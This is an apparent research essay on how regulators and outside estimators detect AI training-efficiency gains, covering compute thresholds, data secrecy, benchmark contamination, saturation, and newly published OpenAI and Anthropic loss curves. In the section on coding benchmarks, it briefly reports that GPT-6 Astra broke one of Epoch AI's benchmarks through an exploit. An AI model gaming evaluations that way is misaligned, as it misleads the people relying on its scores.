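The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, expects the gap to grow. A public release takes safety filters, product design, legal review and extra training in skills that the company doesn't need for its own research. As models become more useful for building their successors, a company has less reason to spend effort on this work. Patel adds that the same delay covers more progress when progress is faster. If efficiency improves 2.8 times a year, a seven-month delay corresponds to a gain of about 1.8 times, compared with about 2.8 times if it improves six times a year.

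The second point is arithmetic, but there is little evidence that the wait is longer in months. The longest well-dated interval, GPT-4's, is also the oldest, and Anthropic published its scores for Mythos Preview much faster. Patel's remedy would limit the delay directly by requiring developers to offer each model to the public for at least 90 days before using it to build the next one. Outsiders still wouldn't know how much compute had gone into the model.

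### Gains that are easy to hide

A regulator might try to learn about new methods by monitoring large computing clusters. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute estimated how much compute it takes to develop such methods. Barnett listed 36 pretraining innovations used in two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, Barnett added up the compute used in all the original paper's experiments, where the paper gave enough detail.

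The experiments behind the Transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a single machine with eight chips, 250,000 times less than the European threshold of 10²⁵. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no training. Many of these are faster ways to do the same mathematics, so researchers only have to check that the hardware runs them well. Barnett calculated that about half of the innovations would still have been possible if nobody could use more compute than GPT-2 took, or more than eight of Nvidia's H100 chips.

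These figures leave out failed experiments and most of the later work to prove that a method holds up at scale, so developers used more compute than this. The figures also cover only published innovations, and closed developers may work on a larger scale. Excluding innovations that needed almost no training, the compute used per innovation grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If that continues, the typical innovation will take 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028, and using that much compute would be much easier to spot.

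For now, a developer can develop a data filter on hardware that no regulator would monitor. The main training run is visible, but outsiders can't tell from it whether the developer used the filter.

A filter is a realistic example, because data seems to account for most of the gain. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) compares the contributions of data and model design between 2019 and 2025. For each year, Patel and Han chose a public training recipe, from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, and a public collection of text. The first collection, OpenWebText, held about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had recommended. The last, Ultra-FineWeb, drew on far more of the web, and a trained classifier picked text likely to improve a model.

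They then trained small models on combinations of old and new recipes with old and new data. The models had learned from different text, so pretraining loss would have been a poor way to compare them. Instead, they used the average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks and repeated runs to reduce the noise. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and six years of better model design cut it by 3.7, or about 1.5 times a year for data and 1.2 times for design. The two effects hardly depended on each other, and adding them together explained 88% of the variation in scores.

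The largest of these runs was a million times smaller than one at the European threshold, and Patel and Han doubt that the ratio holds for frontier models. A small model has limited capacity and gains a lot from carefully chosen text. A large model can absorb more mediocre text, and too strict a filter leaves so little that the model has to be trained on the same text many times. They also think efficiency is the wrong measure of much work on model design, which has mainly helped to keep very large training runs from breaking down.

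If data matters even half as much at the frontier, secrecy about it is a serious obstacle. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can examine its architecture, but the download doesn't include the training text. In the transparency index, companies disclosed only 15% of the items about their data's properties, the lowest share for any category. Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits give companies another reason to disclose little about their data, so they are unlikely to disclose much more soon.

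### Is there a "secret sauce"?

If a few companies have efficient methods that others lack, a trend fitted to the whole industry will understate what those companies can do. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, looked for such differences among 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used a regression to explain each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, by its training compute, release period and developer. They attributed the remaining variation to the individual model.

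Progress shared by all developers made compute 7.5 times more effective between the first period and the last. Differences between companies were larger. Compared with small developers, DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much out of its compute and Microsoft about 60 times as much. The paper counts the use of teacher models as part of the "secret sauce", so some of the most efficient small models may owe their scores to the training of a bigger one. At the frontier, compute accounted for 80% to 90% of performance.

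The result is weakest for the most secretive companies. OpenAI is estimated to be about 10 times as efficient as small developers, but the published standard error gives a 95% range from roughly one-fifth as efficient to more than 500 times as efficient. The estimates for Anthropic and xAI are about as imprecise.

Secrecy also affects the finding about the frontier. For large closed models, Mertens and colleagues had to use estimates of size and data from a website, LifeArchitect.ai. They put GPT-4.5 at about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP and found it inefficient for an OpenAI model. In their regression, ten times the compute adds 0.79 points, and compute accounts for 2.9 points of GPT-4.5's lead over Llama 2 70B. If the compute estimate is ten times too high, that falls to 2.1, and the regression has wrongly attributed 0.8 points of efficiency to compute. The researchers repeated the analysis without the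 website's figures and still found that compute mattered most, but this excluded the large closed models, which are the ones in question.

They also found wide variation within companies. After allowing for developer and release period, models near the top of the range used their compute 41 times more efficiently than models near the bottom. A threefold gain from a data filter would be indistinguishable from that variation if it appeared in only one model. Outsiders would need to see the gain in several models, and if the developer releases only a few a year, waiting for them can take longer than the analysis.

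### How long each stage lasts

The available dates give the following ranges.

| Stage | Delay | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| First internal use to scores and partner access | 6 weeks | **Single case:** Claude Mythos Preview |
| End of training to public release | About 7 months | **Single firm case:** GPT-4. An unconfirmed report gives about 6 months, without a release, for "Metis" |
| Internal use with no release | At least 3 months | **Single company:** Anthropic's unreleased model of August 2026 |
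| Public preview to model card | 3 weeks | **Single case:** Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Finished paper to publication | Up to 6 months, or never | **Single company:** Google DeepMind |
| Release to a compute figure from the developer | None to 10 months or more | Several companies, from IBM and Writer to Anthropic |

Adding up the rows would overstate the delay, because some of the stages overlap. A paper can be under embargo while the model it describes is already on sale, and outsiders often publish their own compute estimate long before the developer gives one. The wait for release, however, adds its full length to the delay, because nobody outside can test the model until it ends. In the data filter example, the developer released its model two months after the training run, and the detection lag was 14 months. If the release had taken seven months, as GPT-4's did, the lag would have been 19 months.

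## When do benchmark scores prove that a cheaper model matches an older one?

Once a model is public, outside estimators can compare it with its predecessors. If it reaches the same benchmark scores as an older model with a third of the training compute, the estimators record a threefold efficiency gain.

The weak step is from equal scores to equal ability. The capability index from the Rosetta Stone paper gives a rough idea of how close the match has to be. If B's true capability is lower than A's by an amount d, the corrected gain is

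gain = (A's compute / B's compute) × e^(−d/k)

where k is the effect of training compute on capability, which Ho and colleagues put at 0.168. In the threefold example, a hidden shortfall of 0.18 units cancels the whole gain. Frontier models in their data improved by about 0.55 units a year, so 0.18 units is only about four months of progress.

The paper's direct comparisons used a looser standard, counting two models as equally capable if both fell within a band 0.3 units wide. By the formula above, a model at the top of a band should need six times the compute of one at the bottom, the same as the paper's central estimate for a year of efficiency gains. Models trained with less compute probably tend to sit low in their band, so this method makes progress look faster than it is. That may be one reason the direct comparisons gave a median gain of 10 times a year and the main method only six.

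### Contamination

A model can score well on a public benchmark because the questions, or close copies of them, were in its training data. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) measured this effect by creating a new benchmark, GSM1k, to match GSM8K, a public set of school maths problems from 2021. People wrote 2,108 problems without using a language model. Other people then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded those on which the answers differed. After a further audit and a step to match the size of the answers to GSM8K's, 1,205 problems remained.

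The new problems were no harder than the old ones. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 old problems and 4.4 new ones. Yet some models did clearly worse on the new problems. Yi-6B-Chat, a small Chinese model, had the largest drop, from 43.7% to 35.7%. GPT-4o lost 0.2 points and Claude 3 Opus gained 2.2. Models with larger drops tended to assign a higher probability to the exact text of the old questions, which suggests that they had partly memorized those questions.

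In this study, contamination mostly raised the scores of small, cheap models and hardly affected those of frontier models, so it doesn't cancel out when the two are compared. Catch-up comparisons usually compare a small new model with a large old one, so contamination makes progress look faster than it is.

Training Meta's Llama 2 70B took about 37 times as much compute as training Microsoft's phi-2. Phi-2 has 2.7 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which took about 2.3 × 10²² FLOP. Llama 2 70B trained on 2 trillion tokens, which took 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP.

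| | Public questions (GSM8K) | Fresh questions (GSM1k) |
|---|---|---|
| phi-2 | 56.6% | 50.4% |
| Llama 2 70B | 55.2% | 54.4% |
| Llama 2 13B | 23.6% | 24.6% |
| Phi-2's efficiency gain over Llama 2 | About 40× | About 30× |

Phi-2 scores slightly higher than Llama 2 70B on the public questions and four points lower on the fresh ones. Meta trained the 13B and 70B Llama 2 models on the same number of tokens, so their scores can be used to convert points into compute. From 13B to 70B, compute rises 5.4-fold and the fresh score rises by 30 points, or about 12 points per doubling of compute. A Llama 2 model that only equalled phi-2's fresh score would therefore need about 20% less compute than the 70B model, which lowers the estimated gain from 37-fold to about 30-fold. Phi-2's small lead on the public questions raises the estimate to about 40-fold instead, so using those questions inflates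 it by about a third.

Other choices affect the result nearly as much. Zhang and colleagues repeated their tests with a different prompt, and the same arithmetic on those scores gives 33-fold for the public questions and 26-fold for the fresh ones. With 1,205 questions, chance could move the four-point gap by about four points either way. The calculation also leaves out the larger models that generated some of phi-2's training text.

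Later attempts to measure contamination without writing a new benchmark have given conflicting results, even for the same model. *DCR* (2025) estimated a contamination level of 36.1% for Qwen 2.5 7B on GSM8K and reduced its score by that proportion, from 59.5% to 38.0%. *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) altered the numbers in the questions and found that Qwen 2.5 7B's rate of reasoning errors rose by only about one percentage point. Gemma 2 2B's rate rose by six points, and two other models did slightly better on the altered questions. DCR's correction is probably too large, since a model may be able to solve many of the questions it has seen without remembering them. Altering the numbers may miss some contamination, because a model that has memorized how to solve a question can still solve it with new numbers.

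Tests with altered questions can also give wrong results. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) examined their own tests of safety benchmarks and demonstrated five kinds of error that could produce a false conclusion without being visible in the reported numbers.

Developers have the training data, so they can search it for copied benchmark questions. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (October 2026) describes a check of 1,535 training tasks against 3,251 benchmark items, including three versions of the coding benchmark Terminal-Bench. The check covered exact matches, near-duplicates and tasks with the same meaning. Such a check can rule out copied questions, but a developer can pass it and still train on thousands of tasks of the same kind as the benchmark's.

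Coding benchmarks have a further weakness, which is that the automated tests used to grade programs can pass incorrect ones. In *Every Benchmark is Broken*, Gabor describes a benchmark whose public tests passed some incorrect programs. Gabor also used a language model to audit Terminal-Bench 2.0, whose tasks had already received an average of three hours of human review each from its creators. In October 2026, Epoch AI began publishing reviews that label benchmarks as verified or flawed. Stewart (2026) announced the reviews in an issue of *The Epoch Brief* that also reported that GPT-6 Astra had found a creative way to break one of Epoch AI's own benchmarks, which is based on board games. Loose grading and exploits both raise scores, so progress will look faster than it is if newer models are better at finding them.

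### Training on the test task

A model can also score higher on a benchmark by practising the same kind of task, without seeing the benchmark's questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, measured this effect on 56 models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. At equal training compute, models trained after November 2023 beat older ones by 7 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and by 19 points on GSM8K, a maths test. The researchers then briefly trained every model on the same practice material, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 maths problems for GSM8K. The older models improved far more, and the gap shrank to half a point on both benchmarks.

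Memorized questions are unlikely to explain the newer models' lead on MMLU. Two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, are normally scored by which answer the model rates as the most probable continuation of the text, and newer models had no advantage under that method. When the researchers rewrote the questions in MMLU's multiple-choice format, the newer models led by 11 to 12 points, and training on multiple-choice questions removed that lead too. The newer models seem to have been better at answering multiple-choice questions without having much more knowledge.

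The practice material removed most of the apparent progress in efficiency since November 2023. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues drew a line through the best scores at each level of compute, once for the older models and once for all models, and measured the area between the two lines. With the practice material, that area fell from 0.18 to 0.03 on MMLU and from 0.42 to 0.08 on GSM8K.

The older models were always close to having the newer models' ability on these tasks, because the practice took very little compute compared with the original training. So even if the newer models really can do the tasks, whatever the reason, the scores after practice are the better guide for a regulator concerned with what people could get a model to do.

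The same problem may affect the twelvefold gain from better data that Patel and Han measured, since they also relied on benchmark scores. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suspect that many "higher quality" datasets raise scores partly because they contain more material resembling the tests.

Ho and colleagues looked for a similar bias in their index and found little. They compared capability estimates from benchmarks that major developers had publicized with estimates from benchmarks that no major developer had reported. Estimates from the publicized benchmarks were 0.12 units higher, a difference that was not statistically significant. But 0.12 units corresponds to a factor of two in compute by the formula above. The test can't rule out an error of that size, and it wouldn't detect any practice that raised scores on both sets equally.

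### Saturation

When models score near the maximum, a small difference in score can reflect a large difference in ability. On a benchmark with a slope of 3, as in the earlier example of the index, going from 50% to 51% corresponds to about 8% more training compute, while going from 97% to 98% corresponds to 2.3 times as much. An estimator who treats 97% and 98% as a match could overstate an efficiency gain more than twofold. But progress in new frontier models looks slower than it is, because even a much better model can't score much higher.

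Flawed questions further lower the maximum score. If 3% of the official answers are wrong, a perfect model scores about 97%. The Stanford AI Lab developed a way to find flawed questions by looking for unusual patterns in models' answers. Across nine widely used benchmarks, experts confirmed that up to 84% of the questions it flagged were flawed. Computing's *Experts uncover flaws in hundreds of AI safety and performance tests* describes a review of more than 440 benchmarks that found weaknesses in almost all of them.

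Even very hard benchmarks now saturate quickly. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, as the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Tech Jack Solutions dates the corrected version to 12 June 2026 and advises against using scores from the first version.

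Tier 4 can show a precise match only for models released between July 2025 and September 2026. The best model of July 2025 scored 5%, so a cheap model with the same score has matched it on only a few problems. The models of September 2026 already score near the maximum.

### Waiting for enough scores

Several benchmarks together are more reliable than one, but their scores become available at different times. Ho and colleagues left out any model with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, so a new model couldn't be included in their estimate until it had scores on four. Epoch AI ran five of the benchmarks itself and collected the rest from other organizations, which test models on their own schedules.

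The wait is likely to be longest for the models that matter most to catch-up estimates. The researchers concentrated on widely cited models, so a cheap, efficient model from a little-known company could enter late or not at all, and progress would look slower until it did. A lower minimum would let models in sooner but with more errors. When the researchers tried different minimums, the overall results barely changed, but lower ones gave more models implausibly high or low capability estimates.

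### Test setup and computation at answer time

Two scores are comparable only if the models took the test under similar conditions. The Decoder, citing research by Epoch AI, reports that one model's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, varied from 74% to 80% depending on the settings. On a benchmark with a slope of 3, that gap is equivalent to a twofold difference in training compute. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on fixing real software bugs, scores moved by up to 11 points with a change of scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps.

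A developer has an incentive to choose settings that suit its new model, while the older model's score may come from a simpler setup. That makes progress look faster than it is. The bias reverses if an independent tester runs the new model under standard settings and compares its score with the best result reported by the older model's developer.

Gains from computation at answer time, which Scher and a critic disagreed about counting, are also easy to mistake for gains in training efficiency. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) calculated what it cost to run several benchmarks between April 2024 and late 2025. The price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of five to ten a year for the most cost-effective models, but the total cost of running a benchmark stayed flat or rose because newer models were larger and reasoned for longer. One result on the puzzle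 benchmark ARC-AGI reportedly cost OpenAI $3,000 to run. An estimator who looks only at scores and training compute would attribute all of that model's advantage to better training. The researchers therefore ask evaluators to publish the price of each run alongside the score.

### Which checks make a match credible, and how long they take

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, in April and found it about eight months behind the frontier (CAISI, 2026). Live in the Future puts the lag at two months on the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose for its own report. CAISI's evaluation combined several useful checks. It used nine benchmarks in five subject areas, all chosen before CAISI saw any results. One benchmark used semi-private questions, and another was a software test that CAISI had built itself.

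At 0.55 units a year, the six-month difference between those lags would change an efficiency estimate about fivefold. Contamination and practice don't explain the whole difference, because the two sets of benchmarks also tested different skills. CAISI's result has weaknesses too. On its security benchmark, V4 Pro scored 32% against 46% for Claude Opus 4.6, but Doolpa's *NIST CAISI Evaluation Lands* (2026) notes that CAISI extrapolated V4 Pro's figure from a subset of the challenges. Some developers called the evaluation a "hit piece" and objected to the held-out tests, which outsiders can't inspect, so they have to trust whoever runs them.

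Evaluators can help by being open about everything except the questions. Epoch AI runs models with the same kind of prompt and publishes logs of their answers, so others can see how it obtained a score. The table shows how much time each check is likely to add after a model's release. The estimates for new questions and practice material are rough, because the studies don't include how long that work took.

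| Check | Error it reduces | Likely added time | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing private test | Contamination | Up to a month | CAISI tested V4 Pro in April 2026 and published on 1 May |
| Newly written test | Contamination | A few months | GSM1k took 2,108 draft problems and three rounds of review |
| Same practice material for both models | Training on the test task | Days or weeks, if the tester can train the models | The extra training used little compute |
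| Several types of task | Strength in one narrow area | None if one tester runs them all | CAISI covered five areas in one evaluation |
| Third-party rerun with the same settings and a record of cost | Test setup and answer-time computation | Up to a month | CAISI's evaluation |

Most of these checks can run at the same time. In the data filter example, outsiders have both the model's scores and a compute estimate three months after its release. That is enough time for a private test and a third-party rerun, so checking the match need not lengthen the detection lag. Writing new questions might lengthen it, unless someone prepares them before the model comes out.

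## How far off were outsiders when developers published their own figures?

In November and December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published internal figures that outsiders had until then had to guess. Outsiders already knew that models were improving faster, though some had expected a smaller speed-up than the internal figures show. Outsiders had not measured a sharp change in OpenAI's pretraining, and their estimates of Anthropic's training compute were typically too high. It is still unclear by how much, because neither company published the compute used for each model.

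### OpenAI's pretraining losses

The OpenAI figures come from *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) by Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist. They cover 13 models from GPT-3.5 onwards, all tested on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's own code. Raschka explains the calculation in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026). At each point in the text, the model gives every possible next token a probability. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 corresponds to a typical probability of 40% for the right token, and GPT-6.2 Astra's loss of 0.761 corresponds to 47%.

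The losses for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 below are from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and the other figures are from 机器之心. AECI is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index, and its scale differs from the one in the Rosetta Stone paper.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | – |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
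| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | – |

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the losses by release date, leaving out the unreleased model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. At the new rate, the loss falls by about 0.12 in nine months, about as much as in five years at the old rate. The ratio is imprecise because the old rate was close to zero, and 机器之心 gives METR's range as roughly four to ten.

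The old rate was also very uneven. Most of the early fall came between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.2, almost three years after GPT-4, was hardly better on this measure, and that improvement resumed with GPT-5.3.

### What outsiders had seen by November

Public capability scores had risen faster in 2026, but by far less than a factor of seven. Using AECI scores from all developers, METR found that growth since October 2025 was 1.4 times the earlier rate, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). An outsider watching benchmarks would have seen a modest speed-up and had no reason to suspect a sharp change in pretraining.

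Benchmarks can miss such a break because a model's ability also depends on its later training. In the table, o1 has the same loss as GPT-4o but scores 15.5 points higher, while GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gap between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes.

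These figures also support an earlier outside judgement. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* linked the acceleration of 2024 to reasoning models and reinforcement learning, and noted a similar though smaller acceleration in METR's time horizons that October. OpenAI's losses show that its pretraining barely improved in that period, so its gains, at least, must have come from elsewhere.

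On 5 December, METR suggested that the mismatch may also arise because models differ in how well they use a longer output (Techkoll, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026). Loss is measured one token at a time and doesn't capture that skill, but many benchmarks let a model write at length before it answers. METR calls this a hypothesis and published it as a note with less review than its usual research reports.

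People who followed OpenAI closely had some warning. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, argues that public information largely explains the bend. Around March 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model called Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw says it was also widely known that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining in the two years before. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied two years of ordinary research and then scaled up with compute it already had. gw offers this as the simplest baseline explanation, not as an established fact.

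If gw is right, the oldest of those gains may date from early 2024. OpenAI published its losses about eight months after Brockman's remark, so outsiders would have waited up to 32 months for the first numerical evidence of them. The nine months since February 2026 are only the time that the bend itself stayed hidden. Brockman's remark was a hint that something had changed, but it didn't indicate the size of the change.

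Revenue was another possible but ambiguous sign. Todd (2026) calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, had grown 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at a rate of 8-fold a year in spring 2026. But OpenAI's revenue had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic's about 10-fold. As Anthropic's share rises, the combined growth rate rises too, even if neither company speeds up.

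### Could the bend be an artefact?

O'Shei (2026) points out in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate* that a model's loss depends on how its tokenizer splits text into tokens. Suppose one tokenizer turns a stretch of code into 1,000 tokens, and a model's average loss per token is 0.90. Another tokenizer, with a larger vocabulary, needs only 970 tokens for the same code. An equally good model using that tokenizer has the same total loss over fewer tokens, so its average is about 0.93. The difference is larger than a year of OpenAI's progress at the old rate.

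OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, roughly doubling the vocabulary, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the published losses don't correct for this. If they don't, GPT-4o and its successors look worse than they should relative to GPT-4, which makes progress before 2026 look too slow and the sevenfold ratio too high. A tokenizer change is a much less likely explanation for the fall in 2026. A new tokenizer would have to split the same code into about 18% more tokens to lower the loss from 0.90 to 0.76 by itself, and GPT-4o's tokenizer produced fewer tokens than GPT-4's.

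Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, worries that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts it, but adds that OpenAI admits to having only a small amount of held-out data. The small size is less of a problem for comparing models, because all of them are tested on the same code and an unusually hard passage raises every model's loss. A bigger weakness is that the data is all code from one company. OpenAI's loss would fall if it put more code in its training data, even if its models became no better at predicting other text. Raschka mentions the amount of code in the mix among the dull but useful things pretraining teams work on.

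The loss figures Kaplan published for Anthropic on 4 December are some evidence that the bend is real. Only the shapes of the two curves are comparable, because Anthropic uses different data and units (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). According to 机器之心, the loss was 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 and 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, a fall of about 0.018 a year. It then fell by about 0.025 a year, to 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026, and by about 0.043 a year, to 0.225 for an unreleased model in November.

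Anthropic's pretraining has therefore sped up too, but more gradually and by a factor of about 2.4. This figure is rough because it comes from pairs of single models, and the last model has no release date. The contrast with OpenAI fits gw's account, in which much of OpenAI's jump was recovery from its own problems.

A common test set would make such comparisons much more reliable. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think a third party could build one for all frontier companies fairly easily. They warn that auditors would still have to examine each company's tokenizer and training objective, because a model trained to do something other than predict the next token can be very capable despite a poor loss.

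### Efficiency or scale?

Even a perfect loss curve doesn't measure efficiency, and Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute in place of dates.

Without compute figures, the flat part of the curve is as hard to interpret as the steep part. GPT-5.2 had about the same loss as GPT-4. If OpenAI trained GPT-5.2's base model with a tenth of GPT-4's compute, training efficiency rose tenfold. If it used the same amount, efficiency did not improve on this measure.

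GPT-4.5 gives a rough idea of how much scale can lower loss. It was larger than GPT-4o, and its loss was 0.028 lower. The fall from GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 Astra is 0.143, about five times as much. If GPT-4.5 took three times the compute of GPT-4o and its whole improvement came from scale, five steps of that size would multiply compute by 3⁵, or about 240. If GPT-4.5 took ten times the compute, the five steps would multiply compute by 100,000.

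The calculation is crude, because the threefold and tenfold figures are assumptions and the effect of a given step may vary with scale. But returns to compute usually shrink as models grow, so the real requirement would probably be larger. OpenAI is unlikely to have scaled up its training runs that much so quickly, even with unused chips. Most of the fall probably came from better methods and data, including data that more closely resembles the test code.

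### How far ahead were Anthropic's unreleased models?

Anthropic's chart also shows how much progress outsiders miss when they can measure only public models. An internal model from August had a loss of 0.238, almost the same as Fable 5.2's 0.237, and 机器之心 dates Fable 5.2 to September. The internal model from November scored 186.3 on AECI, 6.9 points above Fable 5.2, the strongest public Claude model.

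The recent trend on METR's chart of AECI scores is about 29 points a year, according to *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026). At that pace, 6.9 points is about three months of progress, so an outsider who had measured every public Claude model perfectly would still have been that far behind Anthropic in November.

The chart also includes OpenAI's public models, but the comparison favours Anthropic, which tested its own models in their best internal setup and OpenAI's in the public one.

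### What if the compute estimates are too high?

Along with its losses, Anthropic reported that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, the upper limit described earlier. McCandlish added that many took far less, and that people outside the company often overestimate how much compute went into its models.

Outsiders can't tell from the limit how large their errors were. An outsider who had put one of these models at 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP now knows the estimate was at least three times too high, but the true figure could be 9 × 10²⁵ or 10²⁵. The limit also applies to "most" models, so Vladimir Nesov's figure of 3 × 10²⁶ for Fable 5.0 could still be right if that model was an exception.

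Some of the error probably comes from relying on chip counts. Kaplan stresses that Anthropic still needs vast amounts of compute for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning, so an outsider who assigns most of a large cluster to one training run will overestimate that run's compute. Circular reasoning may be another source of error. If an outsider infers compute from a model's ability by assuming the efficiency of older models, every improvement in methods raises the estimate and hides the efficiency gain.

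If outsiders overestimate a model's compute threefold, they understate its efficiency threefold. For the rate of progress between two models, what matters is whether the error changed:

estimated gain = true gain × (overestimate for the older model / overestimate for the newer one)

Suppose a developer trains a model with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and matches its performance with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026, a sixfold gain in a year. The table shows the gain an outsider would infer under different estimation errors.

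| Overestimate for the 2025 model | Overestimate for the 2026 model | Compute estimates (FLOP) | Estimated gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 6 × 10²⁵ and 10²⁵ | 6× |
| 3× | 3× | 1.8 × 10²⁶ and 3 × 10²⁵ | 6× |
| 1.5× | 3× | 9 × 10²⁵ and 3 × 10²⁵ | 3× |
| None | 3× | 6 × 10²⁵ and 3 × 10²⁵ | 2× |
| 3× | None | 1.8 × 10²⁶ and 10²⁵ | 18× |

A constant error does not affect the estimated rate of progress, but a growing overestimate makes progress look too slow. The same increase in error biases the annual rate less when it is spread over a longer period. If the overestimate grows from nothing to threefold over four years, it lowers each year's apparent gain by a factor of about 1.3, so a true rate of 6 times a year looks like 4.6.

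The error has probably grown for closed developers, because they now disclose much less than they did in 2020. It also doesn't cancel out when an estimator compares models from different companies. The compute figures for Meta's Llama models are well known, so comparing a Claude model with them includes the full error in Claude's figure.

The last row of the table shows a risk in using the new disclosure. Anthropic's limit applies to models released in 2026, so an estimator who corrects those figures but leaves older Claude models overestimated will find a false burst of progress. Any correction should extend to the older models or come with a note that the two sets of figures are no longer comparable.

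Errors in compute estimates affect the Rosetta Stone method in a similar way. Its equation finds the quality of a model's methods by subtracting k log F, where F is compute, from the model's capability. A threefold overestimate of F subtracts an extra 0.168 × log 3, or 0.185 units. Frontier methods improved by 0.297 units a year in that study, so the developer's methods would look about seven months less advanced than they are. A twofold overestimate would make them look nearly five months less advanced.

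### What METR saw inside Anthropic

METR had seen some of Anthropic's internal figures before any of this became public. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, its staff examined benchmark scores for unreleased models, training metrics and records of compute, headcount and AI use, and held about 15 interviews. The work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. METR neither asked for nor received access to the models themselves, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026).

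Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The public evidence is the AECI trend, which METR found has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated.

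METR's estimate for all developers, 1.4, is lower than the one for Anthropic alone. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or that other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

Many outsiders had expected less. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that METR's team had not anticipated a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. The internal models make it hard to defend the view that Mythos Preview was a one-time jump and the pace was otherwise unchanged, which was a possible reading of the public models alone.

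METR's most useful finding for estimating efficiency is that the acceleration didn't come from faster growth in training compute. METR was confident of this but less sure how much of the acceleration was due to AI helping with the research, which it guessed was about 80%.

The Rosetta Stone figures show roughly what the finding implies. In that study, frontier capability rose by about 0.55 units a year, 0.30 from better methods and 0.25 from more compute. At 1.9 times that pace, it would rise by about 1.05 units a year. If compute still adds 0.25, methods must add 0.80, or 2.7 times as much as before. Converted to training compute with the same k, the yearly gain from methods rises from sixfold to more than a hundredfold.

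The hundredfold figure is not credible as a measurement, because it applies an industry average to one company, k is very uncertain, and some of what it counts as "methods" is reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. The direction is more trustworthy, since if progress speeds up and growth in compute does not, a larger share of the progress is coming from something else.

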